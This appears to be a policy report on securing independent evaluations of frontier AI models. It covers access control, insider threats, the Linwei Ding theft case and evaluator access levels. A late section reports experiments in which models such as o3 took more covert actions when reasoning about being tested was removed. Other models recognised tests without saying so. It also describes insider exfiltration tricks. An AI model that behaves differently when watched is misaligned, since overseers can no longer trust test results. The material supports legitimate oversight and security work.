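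Suppose the Pentagon hires E to test a model and requires a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor. E then hires V to do some of the work. If V will hold controlled unclassified information on its own computers, it needs the same kind of certificate, and E must confirm that V has it before awarding the work. If V will hold only routine contract information, Level 1 is enough. V must apply the same rules to any firm it hires. If V works entirely inside E's certified system and never handles the information on its own computers, those computers may need no certificate, which is a good reason to have testers work inside E's system.

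CMMC would not apply to our original case because the Pentagon is not a customer, so A, E, P and V would have to write their own clauses. Hurel and colleagues suggest several, including a security assessment of the evaluator before it receives access, notice of any breach, destruction of data at the end and agreed steps for ending access. Their suggestions come from expert workshops and earlier research, mostly on protecting closed models and weights. They also call for data on how well the controls work, which suggests that little exists.

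### RAND's five security levels

The most influential work in that earlier research is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, published in May 2024. They reviewed past attacks and interviewed specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could succeed with each.

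Nevo and colleagues grouped the attacks into nine categories. Attackers might run their own code on the developer's machines, use stolen credentials, undermine the access control system or bypass it. They might also gain deeper access to data or networks, enter a building, or tamper with a supplier's product. The last two categories are AI-specific attacks and "human intelligence", which includes bribing or threatening staff. The researchers then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

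| Level | Attacker that the system should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and malicious insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

To reduce the risk from insiders, the study recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, hardening the interfaces staff use to work with the models, and running an insider-threat programme. It judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would need government help.

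Developers have since used the levels to set goals. The February 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* matched dangerous abilities to RAND levels and recommended higher levels for models that could automate AI research. Hurel and colleagues cite the study as evidence for their ratings of weight theft. But RAND does not certify anyone, so a developer that cites level 3 is describing an aim or its own judgement. The levels also concern weights, so P could protect A's weights perfectly and still lose E's secret questions.

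### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that connects thousands of them into a supercomputer. The first indictment cited more than 500 files, and a later one cited more than 1,000. He took knowledge of how to build and run training systems, which could help a competitor even without a finished model.

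Google had given Ding access to confidential information for his job, so a stronger login would not have stopped him. Controls on moving files out were more relevant. The 2024 indictment alleged that he pasted the contents of source files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection.

Prosecutors said he also never told Google about his roles at two Chinese technology companies, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. While he was in China promoting one of the companies, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he appeared to be in the office. The badge was genuine, so the badge reader would have accepted it. Comparing badge records with his login locations might have exposed the trick.

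According to the indictment, Google detected a separate batch of uploads in December 2023 and questioned Ding. He said he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google discovered the earlier uploads only after learning that he had presented himself as the head of his own company at an event in Beijing. The December alert was correct, and searching his older activity then could have revealed the earlier uploads.

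An exit procedure would have come too late because the earlier files were already in Ding's personal account, which Google could not close just by ending his employment. He downloaded them from that account to his own computer less than two weeks before he left.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that federal judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of the verdict in August but left the trade-secret convictions in place. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended at the time that he would benefit the Chinese government.

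On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

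### Finding one insider among 1,000 users

Suppose P grows to 1,000 users, and one of them steals something during the year. P reviews each user's activity once, with software that has a 90% chance of flagging a thief and a 1% chance of flagging an honest user. On average, the software will flag about ten of the 999 honest users, so the chance that a flagged user is the thief is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 9.99), or about 8%.

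| Software | Thieves flagged, on average | Honest users flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged user is the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |
| Requires two independent signals, each like the first row | 0.81 | 0.1 | 89% |

Catching every thief barely improves the result, because almost all the alerts come from honest users. Reducing false alarms improves it far more. Requiring two signals looks best, but that figure is correct only if the signals are unrelated among honest users. They may be related, since a tester with a deadline may both work at night and download a lot of transcripts.

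Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse. If P checks every user on each of 250 working days, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 2,500 false alerts a year. Investigating them at an hour each would take more than one full-time employee. If the thief is active on ten of those days, about nine alerts would be correct, or roughly one in 280.

In an evaluation environment, software that looks for unusual behaviour may also flag the people doing the most useful work, because a red-teamer's job is to attack a model, often with strange prompts and at great speed.

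There is little public evidence on how often monitoring catches insiders. The National Insider Threat Task Force assesses whether agencies have implemented the standards, but that doesn't measure how many thefts they stopped. Manning was caught because she confided in someone who reported her. Edward Snowden, a contractor who took files from the National Security Agency, identified himself in 2013. WikiLeaks began publishing secret CIA files known as Vault 7 in 2017, more than four years after the standards appeared. The task force published a further framework in November 2018 to help agencies go beyond the minimum, according to SecurityWeek.

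These cases suggest that P should not rely on software to pick out a suspicious person, though they can't establish that monitoring fails, since an agency that stops a theft may never announce it. P will get more from blocking the few actions that no tester needs, such as copying A's weights to an outside address, and from alerts on attempts at them, which honest users will rarely set off. Detailed logs are still worth keeping, because P will need them once it has a reason to investigate.

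### Who should watch the evaluators

Monitoring also gives power to whoever reads the results. If A, the company under test, monitors E's testers as an agency monitors its staff, it may learn which weaknesses they have found before E is ready to report them. A could then prepare a rebuttal or end their access on a technicality. Testers who know this may avoid the questions most likely to annoy A, which would weaken their independence.

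A has a fair case for some monitoring, because an evaluator with harmful intentions could copy much of a model's behaviour through systematic questions. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for reviewing query patterns, but treat session logging and review as a joint responsibility. Google supported their project, and a developer would understandably prefer to do its own checks. For an independent evaluation, however, A should not have the full text of E's queries.

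A neutral operator could hold the logs. The developer would give the operator its rules for recognising attempts to copy the model, and the operator would run them and report only the matches. For all other activity, the developer would see the account number, the time and the amount of data, but not the questions. The operator could release full text only when the developer and the evaluator both agree, or when an arbitrator named in the contract decides that a suspected theft justifies it. The evaluator should receive a record of everything the operator discloses. The contract should also adopt the protection in Executive Order 13587, so that nobody uses the logs to find a tester who has lawfully reported a danger to the authorities.

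A and E would both rely on P's administrators, so P should separate the people who run the models from those who manage the logs, and require two of its staff to approve any access to E's questions. P's neutrality also depends on who pays it. If A provides most of P's income, E has reason to ask for an outside auditor who can check what P has shown to A.

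## Deciding access by attributes rather than roles, from 2014

P has less to watch for if each tester can reach only what her task requires. To limit access this way, P has to use the agreements between developers and evaluators to decide each request. Many organisations base these decisions on job roles. In 2014 NIST published a guide to a more flexible method, which bases them on facts about the user, the model, the action and the circumstances.

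### Why roles multiply

In role-based access control, an operator grants permissions to a role and then assigns people to it. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn, two NIST researchers, described the method in 1992. P might create a "log reviewer" role that can read activity records but cannot open any model. P gives a reviewer the role when she joins and removes it when she leaves. To see who may read the logs, P only has to list the people in that role.

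Roles work well where jobs are stable and everyone in the same job needs the same access. At P, a tester's permissions depend on whose model she is testing, how deep her access goes, what she is testing for and who employs her. Suppose P hosts five developers, offers AL1 to AL3, runs tests in four domains (cyberattack, biology, chemistry and autonomy), and treats evaluators' own employees differently from contractors. A separate role for each combination would require up to 5 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 120 roles, though some combinations may never occur. A sixth developer would add up to 24 more.

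*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) calls this "role explosion". It makes mistakes more likely, because an administrator facing 120 similar roles may give a tester a broad one to save time. Roles work even less well for conditions that change from hour to hour, since P could not sensibly move a tester to a different role every time she switched laptops.

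The same facts need only 5 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 14 attribute values, and a sixth developer adds one more. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of attributes, because a role already includes its permissions, while the 14 values grant no access until someone writes a rule that uses them.

### Four kinds of fact

In December 2011 the Federal Chief Information Officers Council, a group of senior technology officials, recommended attribute-based access control (ABAC) for sharing information between agencies, although there was not yet an agreed federal definition of it. NIST (2014) observed that vendors had spent a decade adding ABAC-like features without agreeing on what they should include, so buyers could not judge the products properly. The guide by Hu and colleagues, SP 800-162, supplied a definition.

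Under that definition, the system grants or refuses a request by comparing a set of facts with a written policy. For the red-teamer, the facts might look like this:

| Kind of attribute | Examples | Who supplies them |
|---|---|---|
| User | Employer, project, completed training | V, E and the training provider |
| Resource | Owner, model version, whether it is helpful-only | A |
| Action | Send a prompt, download a transcript | The request itself |
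| Circumstances | Date, time, state of her laptop | P |

Older methods are special cases of attribute-based access control. Role-based control uses a single attribute, the user's role, and a list of named people who may open a file uses only the user's identity.

Hu and colleagues say their guide does not compare ABAC with the alternatives, so it explains how to use ABAC but is not evidence that it prevents more theft than roles do.

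### One request, step by step

At 10:00 on the second Wednesday, the red-teamer sends a prompt to A's unreleased model. Hu and colleagues divide the handling of such a request among several components.

The policy enforcement point is a gateway in front of the model. It holds the prompt and requests a decision from the policy decision point, which gets the facts it needs from the policy information point. V's system confirms that she works there, E's project list includes her, A's consent is still in effect, and P's records show that her laptop has its security updates. The decision point applies the rule to these facts and returns "allow", and the gateway passes the prompt to the model.

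P's staff use a fourth component, the policy administration point, to write, test and store the rules in advance. P should not let one administrator change both the rules and the facts, because she could then give herself access to anything.

The gateway must also be the only route to A's model. If an engineer leaves open a maintenance connection that bypasses the gateway, the rule has no effect on requests sent over that connection.

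P should log the account number with every access decision. ABAC can work without knowing who the user is, and Hu and colleagues warn that an organisation could then lose track of who did what. If P logged only that "a trained contractor on the cyber project" downloaded 200 transcripts, it would not know which contractor did it, just as with a shared login.

### A rule for the red-teamer

Access rules usually begin as ordinary sentences. A's agreement with E might say that "E's testers may question the model during the project, using approved equipment". Before P can turn this into a rule a computer can apply, someone has to decide whether "E's testers" includes V's staff and which laptops count as approved. Deciding this is useful even if P never adopts ABAC, because A and E may discover that they understood the sentence differently.

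P's rule uses a project record, which lists the project's members, models, access level, test domain, permitted employers and dates. The symbol ∈ means "is one of".

```
ALLOW user u to take action a on model m at time t
IF at least one project j meets every condition:

  1. Assignment   u ∈ members(j) AND m ∈ models(j)
  2. Access       a ∈ actions(level(j), domain(j))
  3. Employer     employer(u, t) ∈ employers(j)
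  4. Training     t ≤ training_expiry(u)
  5. Device       managed(device, t) AND updated(device, t)
  6. Dates        start(j) ≤ t ≤ end(j)
  7. Consent      owner(m) consents to j at time t

OTHERWISE REFUSE
```

The last line is default denial, which means the system refuses anything the rule does not expressly allow, including a request for which a fact is missing. For example, if V's system returns no employer for the red-teamer, condition 3 fails.

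The project record also links each access level to the developer it applies to. Suppose the red-teamer later joins another project, which gives her AL3 access to B's model. If P recorded only that her developers are A and B and that her levels are AL1 and AL3, a rule that checked the two lists separately would give her AL3 access to A's model too. P's rule prevents this by requiring a single project to meet every condition.

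P names the members of each project, which gives up one of ABAC's main attractions. Hu and colleagues value ABAC partly because owners can admit people they have never heard of. For example, a hospital may want any nurse in its heart department to be able to open a heart patient's records, including one who started that morning. A does not want every qualified red-teamer to have access to its unreleased model, so P uses attributes to narrow a list of named people and still has to maintain that list.

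### Four requests

The red-teamer's project gives her AL1 access to A's model, and both the project and V's contract end on the third Friday. P's system would decide these four requests as follows:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Second Wednesday: a prompt to A's model from a laptop that P manages | Allow | One project meets all seven conditions |
| Fourth Monday: the same prompt from the same laptop | Refuse | The contract and project have expired, so condition 6 fails |
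| Second Wednesday: a prompt to B's model | Refuse | No project includes both her and B's model, so condition 1 fails |
| Second Wednesday: a prompt to A's model from her own laptop | Refuse | P does not manage the laptop, so condition 5 fails |

P should have disabled V-417 by the fourth Monday. The date condition protects A if that step failed, for example because an overnight script still had its API key.

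B is also protected if E adds B's model to the project by mistake. Condition 1 would pass, but condition 7 would fail because B never agreed.

In the last request, the red-teamer logs in with the right key and is on the right project, but P cannot tell whether her personal laptop has software that copies A's answers. P might still let her use that laptop for something less sensitive, such as a training course.

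She should be able to find out why the system refused her and whom to ask for help. Hu and colleagues expect a new system to turn away some people who have important work to do, however carefully its policy is written. For her own project, "this laptop is not managed" is a helpful message. For B's model, P should report only that the request failed, because a more detailed reply could confirm that B has an unreleased model at the facility.

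### Zero trust

Organisations used to concentrate their defences at the edge of their network. A user who got past the edge could often reach many systems inside, and so could an attacker with that user's password. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, August 2020) compares this to an airport, where passengers pass one security check and then move freely around the terminal.

Zero trust moves the check closer to each resource. It assumes that an attacker may already be inside the network, so a connection from P's own building is trusted no more than one from outside. Permission to use one resource does not grant access to another. The idea predates the 2020 publication. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, argued in 2004 against relying on network location, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester.

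A zero-trust system can use ABAC to make its access decisions. NIST keeps the enforcement point from the earlier guide and splits the decision point in two. A policy engine decides whether to allow access, using rules about attributes, and a policy administrator signals the gateway to open or close the connection. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft practice guide, lists facts that can inform the decision, including the user's role, the health of the device, the sensitivity of the resource and whether the user is behaving consistently. P should be careful about using consistency of behaviour, since a red-teamer's job involves unusual behaviour.

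P also has to choose how often to check. Under NIST's approach, the operator grants access for one session at a time and checks again during the session as its policy requires. Suppose the red-teamer's script sends 10,000 prompts over eight hours. P could check her employment every five minutes, which would take 96 checks instead of the 10,000 needed to check at every prompt. If V dismissed her during the night and recorded it at once, the script would stop within about five minutes.

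The name "zero trust" is partly misleading. P no longer treats a connection's origin as a reason to trust it, but P still relies on V to know who works there and on its own policy engine to apply the rule correctly. NIST describes the zero trust principles as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. GAO's 2026 finding about federal agencies' incomplete zero trust plans suggests that the agencies are still some way from it.

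### The controls in SP 800-53

Two entries in SP 800-53 deal directly with attributes. AC-3(13) requires an organisation that adopts it to enforce an attribute-based policy. According to the copy in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, the organisation also chooses the attributes, so a rule based on job titles and office hours would meet the wording but do little to protect A's model.

AC-3(13) in the catalogue treats reading, writing and deleting as "action attributes", whereas Hu and colleagues say in the 2014 guide that operations do not have attributes. P can ignore this difference in vocabulary because both approaches let a rule depend on what the user is trying to do.

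AC-16 covers the attributes themselves. Its examples, reprinted in CSF Tools' *AC-16*, include nationality and contractor affiliation. The parts most relevant to P, given in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, require the organisation to set the permitted values for each attribute, audit changes, and review the attributes at intervals it chooses. If someone changed the red-teamer's access level from AL1 to AL3, the audit record should show who did it.

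Under enhancement AC-16(1), the system attaches attributes dynamically as people create and combine information. When the red-teamer saves a transcript from A's model, for example, the system should label the file with A as owner from the start. Otherwise P could protect the model but leave its most revealing answers in an unlabelled folder. CSF Tools shows no baseline that includes this enhancement, so P would have to choose to add it.

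None of this is specific to AI. The record for NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) lists the new entries in the August 2025 release, which belong to the control families on system acquisition and integrity. For AI testing, the 2026 scale of access levels is more useful because it gives P a starting point for condition 2.

### Stale and false facts

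ABAC shifts much of the risk from errors in the permission list to errors in the attributes. Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2019) point out in *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* that a wrong attribute has the same effect whether it comes from carelessness, delay or malice. If V's records still show a dismissed tester as employed, P's system will apply its rule correctly and let her in.

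Stored copies often cause this problem. Checking with V on every request would be slow, so P may keep V's last answer for a while. Hu and colleagues give the example of a ship with an unreliable connection, which can carry a copy of its crew's attributes because the crew hardly changes during a voyage. P has a good connection and a changing group of contractors, so it should keep copies for a much shorter time.

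P should check some facts more often than others. It could check training once a day, since certificates rarely change, but it should check employment every few minutes and have A's system report a withdrawal of consent immediately. P must also decide in advance what to do if V's system goes down. For AL1 work, P might accept an answer up to an hour old so that a brief fault doesn't stop the test, but for AL3 work it should refuse access because the possible loss is greater.

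Some users may try to change the attributes that determine their access. For example, a tester who can relabel a transcript as public may be able to take it out of the facility without breaking any rule. Users should not be able to edit these attributes, and a digital signature that ties a file to its labels can let the system detect changes.

Under a strict rule, most errors lead to refusals. Suppose P's system judges each of the seven conditions correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are unrelated. It would judge all seven correctly for about 93% of entitled testers (0.99⁷) and wrongly refuse the other 7%. A person who should fail on exactly one condition would get in about 1% of the time, and one who should fail on two would get in about once in 10,000 attempts.

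The 99% figure is invented, but the imbalance would remain at other low error rates. The imbalance is good for security, but if honest testers keep getting refused, P's administrators will come under pressure to remove conditions or grant permanent exceptions. P should therefore count wrongful refusals, correct the records that caused them, and give every exception an end date.

### Whose facts to trust

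With ABAC, A has to trust several organisations, any of which could be careless or have a reason to mislead, rather than just whoever maintains a simple access list. P should take each fact from the organisation that knows it first-hand.

| Fact | Best source | Problem with an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | V | E may not hear about a dismissal for days |
| Project membership | E | V may know only that she still works there |
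| Training | Whoever ran the course | The tester could claim a course she never took |
| Device state | P's management software | An infected laptop could report that it is healthy |
| Consent | A | E wants the test to go ahead |

The 2019 guide by Hu and colleagues suggests grading the sources. Their example gives low confidence to facts that people report about themselves and medium confidence to facts from a source whose identity the system has verified. High confidence requires more, such as the original source or a service agreement with a verified one. P could accept medium confidence for AL1 and require high confidence for AL3. Its agreement with V could also let P check a sample of V's answers against the payroll.

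P could make this attribute assurance easier for a two-person group by letting one member confirm each fact by hand, with each confirmation expiring after a short period. This is slower and less reliable, but probably good enough for AL1 access to a model with its normal safeguards.

The organisations must also use terms the same way. Hu and colleagues describe one organisation that uses "Job Lead" where another uses "Task Lead". The two versions of "AL3" are more serious, because P's rule could let someone download the weights when A never intended to allow it. P should list the actions that each level allows and have A approve the list.

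P doesn't need to collect every underlying fact. If A's agreement admits only citizens of certain countries, V can confirm that the red-teamer qualifies without revealing her nationality. P would hold less personal information, so a theft would expose less. But anyone who saw that P had admitted her to a project with a nationality condition could infer that she met it, so P needs to protect the decision log as well.

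### Who can reach the model

Before A hands over its model, it may reasonably ask P for the names of everyone who could open it. Under role-based control, P can list the people in the relevant roles. Under attribute-based control (ABAC), the question is harder to answer because access depends on facts that P may not look up until someone makes a request. Hu and colleagues warn that an organisation might have to simulate a request from every known user to find out.

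This is manageable at P's size. With 1,000 users, six models and five possible actions, P would simulate 30,000 requests, which a computer could do quickly if it already had the facts. P could run the simulation every night and assume that each user has a properly managed laptop, so the list includes everyone who might get in. The list would still go out of date whenever V or E changed a record, so P should also alert A when someone new becomes able to open its model.

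Combining roles with attributes gives A a firmer answer. P could create a handful of roles, such as tester, log reviewer and model custodian, and have each role set the maximum permissions for its members. The attribute rule could then only remove permissions. If 60 people hold the tester role, A knows that at most 60 people can send prompts to its model, however the other attributes change. P avoids creating 120 roles and still has a short list to check.

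### When developers' rules conflict

Developers can set different rules without causing a conflict, because P applies each developer's rule to that developer's own model. For example, A might accept contractors while B allows only evaluators' own employees.

The two rules can conflict over material that belongs to both A and B. Suppose E produces a report comparing the two models' answers to the same dangerous questions. A's rule would let the red-teamer read it, but B's would not. Hu and colleagues recommend that shared material generally follow the most restrictive policy, subject to what the organisations have agreed. Under that recommendation, P would refuse her, but E's employees could still read the report.

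Under that approach, nobody could read the joint report if A admits only people working in the United States and B only people working in Britain. P should look for such conflicts before testing begins. E could keep A's and B's answers in separate files and put only the scores in the shared report, under a rule that both developers approve.

P's rule also doesn't cover any copies of the transcripts that E keeps on its own computers, where a looser rule may apply. A's agreement with E should require E either to apply rules at least as strict as P's or to leave the transcripts at P.

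### The owner's veto

Condition 7 gives A a veto over access to its own model, so the red-teamer cannot continue without A's consent, even if E, V and P all want her to. The veto is necessary because A bears most of the loss if its model leaks. It also prevents a mistake in P's project records from exposing a developer that never agreed to the project.

A could misuse the veto, though. If the red-teamer found on the second Thursday that the model gives dangerous help, A might withdraw its consent before she could confirm the result. P's system would treat this like a withdrawal after a leak.

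The agreement should let A suspend access immediately, since a delay could be disastrous if someone were stealing the model. But A should have to give E and P a reason within a day, and the neutral arbitrator who settles disputes over the logs could judge whether it was adequate. If it was not, A should restore access and make up the lost working days. P should also record each suspension so that E can mention it when publishing the results, even if A still refuses to reopen the model.

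### Testing the policy

A rule can contain a mistake even when the facts it checks are correct. If a programmer writes "or" instead of "and" between two conditions, a tester with current training might get in without A's consent. The mistake could go unnoticed for months because honest testers would have no reason to complain.

P can test its rule thoroughly because the rule is small. For any one project, each of the seven conditions either passes or fails, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The system should allow a request only when all seven pass and refuse it in the other 127 cases. P can test all 128 combinations automatically whenever someone changes the rule.

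It should add edge cases, such as a request one minute after the project ends or one for which V's system returns no answer. It also needs a tester with two projects, to confirm that the system doesn't combine the access level of one with the model of the other. A and B should be able to submit their own test cases. These tests would show that the rule works as intended, but they would not detect out-of-date employment records at V.

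### When ABAC is worth the cost

Hu and colleagues say that ABAC is more complicated, and therefore more costly, than simpler systems, and that building and maintaining it may cost more than it is worth in the long run. This is informed judgement, since the guide contains no measurements of ABAC's costs or error rates.

Adoption seems to have been slower than some people expected. According to the abstract of the talk *Presentation 9. Attribute assurance for attribute based access control*, the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2020, 70% of enterprises would use ABAC as their main way to protect critical assets, up from less than 5%. In June 2019 the second guide by Hu and colleagues still described role-based control as perhaps the most widely deployed scheme and ABAC as an emerging alternative. The two statements are about different things, but they give P no reason to assume that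 most organisations have already switched to ABAC.

If P hosted two developers and ten testers, all at AL1, it could manage with a list of names for each model, an end date beside each name and a weekly check with V and E. ABAC becomes worthwhile when there are many combinations to manage or when access decisions depend on things that change during the day. P's five developers and three access levels probably justify it. Hu and colleagues advise starting with resources the organisation already understands and documents well, so P could begin with one developer's model and keep its existing roles for everything else.

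## Outside evaluators gain access to frontier models, 2022 to early 2026

An access rule like P's can only enforce terms that A and E have already agreed on. In 2022, A and E would have had few examples of such terms to copy. Outside testers could download a publicly released model, or use an API key that gave them much the same access as a paying customer. Researchers then began to design ways for evaluators to see more of a model without receiving a copy.

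### From open release to structured access

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download, study and retrain them. This suits testers well, but the developer can never take the copies back.

With an ordinary API key, the weights stay on the developer's servers, but the tester learns much less. Charnock and colleagues point out that the public version's safety filters can hide what a model can do, and that request limits may leave a tester with too few answers for a reliable result. A tester who must wait for the public release also can't warn anyone beforehand.

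Under structured access, the developer keeps the model and offers selected functions through a controlled interface. For example, A could let E turn off the safety filters, see the probability of each word or retrain a copy that stays on A's servers. A can grant each function separately and withdraw it when the project ends. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Shevlane among the works that proposed structured access.

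In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager distinguished several kinds of access to a model, including sampling its answers, inspecting its internals and modifying it. According to Hurel and colleagues, Bucknall and Trager found little clarity about which functions researchers would find most useful.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta gave outside researchers it had approved the files for its new LLaMA model. The complete model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer file-sharing system.

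Meta chose who could receive the model, but it could not control what happened to the recipients' copies, even by closing a researcher's account.

Even careful vetting becomes unreliable when many people hold a copy of a model's weights, because one leak is enough to make the model public for good. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer sends its weights to 500 researchers, and each has a 99.8% chance of keeping them safe. The chance that all 500 succeed is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a leak is more likely than not.

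Hurel and colleagues class the leak as accidental exposure caused by human and technical errors. They rely on a letter that two US senators sent to Meta in June 2023. Accidental exposure describes Meta's part in the leak, but whoever posted the files may have done so on purpose. Structured access would have helped in either case, since the researchers would have had no weights to post.

### What the EU Code requires

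The European Commission published its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The Code sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, including the duty to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

Developers that sign commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Charnock and colleagues describe the more detailed terms:

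- For monitoring after release, outside evaluators should be able to use the versions with the fewest safety measures and see the models' written reasoning.
- Evaluations must cover how well the safeguards work, including when someone is trying to defeat them.
- Evaluation teams should receive the model's standing instructions, training data, test sets and earlier results, where these suit the risk and the method.
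- At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

The AI Act requires developers of these models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on. The Code calls for each signatory to set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker it intends to resist, including insiders. Evaluators with accounts are also insiders, so a developer has to give them access and also guard against them.

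The Code leaves "appropriate" access largely undefined. Developers can meet the standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, but the Code doesn't list the functions that belong to each. AEF-1, a separate standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is similarly general and requires "sufficient technical access" for whatever the evaluator is assessing. A and E could both cite these documents and still disagree about whether E may see the model's internal calculations.

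### How the access levels came about

Charnock and colleagues wrote their January 2026 paper to make the Code's wording more concrete. They began with public evaluation reports, records of access that companies had given, and existing standards. For more ambitious methods, they used research on open-weight models, on which outsiders can already try any method. They then sorted the methods using earlier literature and discussions with experts.

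They matched AL1 to the Code's phrase best practice, AL2 to state of the art and AL3 to more innovative. This is their own interpretation, and they warn that best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply with the Code.

Their survey found that the access evaluators received varied widely. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The survey found no company that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. The Sonnet 4.5 evaluation was too short to meet even AL1, the lowest access level, which assumes at least 20 business days.

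Some evaluators had received parts of AL2. OpenAI had let outsiders retrain models on their own data and see word probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards and explained how these worked and where they were known to fail. About its internal test results, OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict them. As of January 2026, the paper had identified no trial in which outside evaluators had white-box access to a closed model.

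These findings come from public documents, so confidential arrangements may have given evaluators more access. The paper describes AL2 as "clearly within reach" because interfaces, contracts and secure hardware can control most of its risks. It supports this with argument and examples from other industries, but no developer has yet tested all of these controls together.

### Why developers hold back

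Developers have good reason to limit access, because even answers to ordinary questions can help a competitor. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its own models on answers collected through large-scale automated queries, a method called distillation. Researchers have also worked out part of a commercial model's architecture from the word probabilities its API returned.

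An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Outside testing also takes time from the developer's staff, who have to set up access, oversee it and answer questions while preparing a release.

Developers also know their systems better than outside evaluators do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them. An evaluator could reasonably accept this and still want enough access to check the developer's own findings.

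### What thin access can miss

Evaluators' strongest recent argument for deeper access concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves better during tests could pass an evaluation and then act differently in public use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), argues that testers with only black-box access should assume evaluation awareness is affecting their results.

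In a joint experiment, Apollo and OpenAI had edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, which an ordinary API would not have let them do. Removing passages about possibly being in a test raised the model's rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough, because the model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic examined the internal calculations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unwritten evaluation awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for written awareness.

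Apollo Research therefore asks for the model's unedited reasoning, the ability to retrain the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to the model's internal calculations. It also wants outside evaluators to get the same access the developer's own evaluators had, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo reads the Code's mention of internal calculations as applying to in-house evaluators, so this last request would extend that access to outside evaluators.

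Apollo's business is testing models, so it benefits from deeper access. Its examples also come from developers' own research or from joint work with a developer. They show that black-box tests can miss important behaviour, but not how often an outsider with deeper access would have found something the developer missed. Even so, the public can't rely on a developer to report every problem it finds in its own product, which is a good reason to give outsiders the means to check.

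### Auditing the company as well as the model

An evaluator can have deep access to a model and still be misled about the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed that independent auditors check a developer's safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors would examine the model, training processes, governance records and the use of computing power, and would interview staff.

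Their proposal covers a company's information security, so an auditor could check whether A closes the accounts of departing contractors. They suggest that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that the developer cannot share directly. This would work only if the auditors could trust the summary, which A might have an interest in shaping.

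They define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. These levels are unrelated to NIST's authenticator assurance levels, which grade login strength, and they differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3. For example, E could have AL3 access to A's model and still provide little assurance if it had to take A's word that this was the version A planned to release.

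AAL-1 represents the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It would give auditors more access and make them less reliant on the company's statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

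Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that carry out or promote outside assessments, so they may gain from the proposed system. But their comparison with financial auditors is fair, since companies already show those auditors commercial secrets under agreed conditions.

### The RUSI taskforce

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, produced the most detailed study of the security risks. Its taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff from AI developers, evaluators and government. Google supported the project. Other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026, and Hurel and colleagues published the results in May. The study covered only closed models and non-government evaluators.

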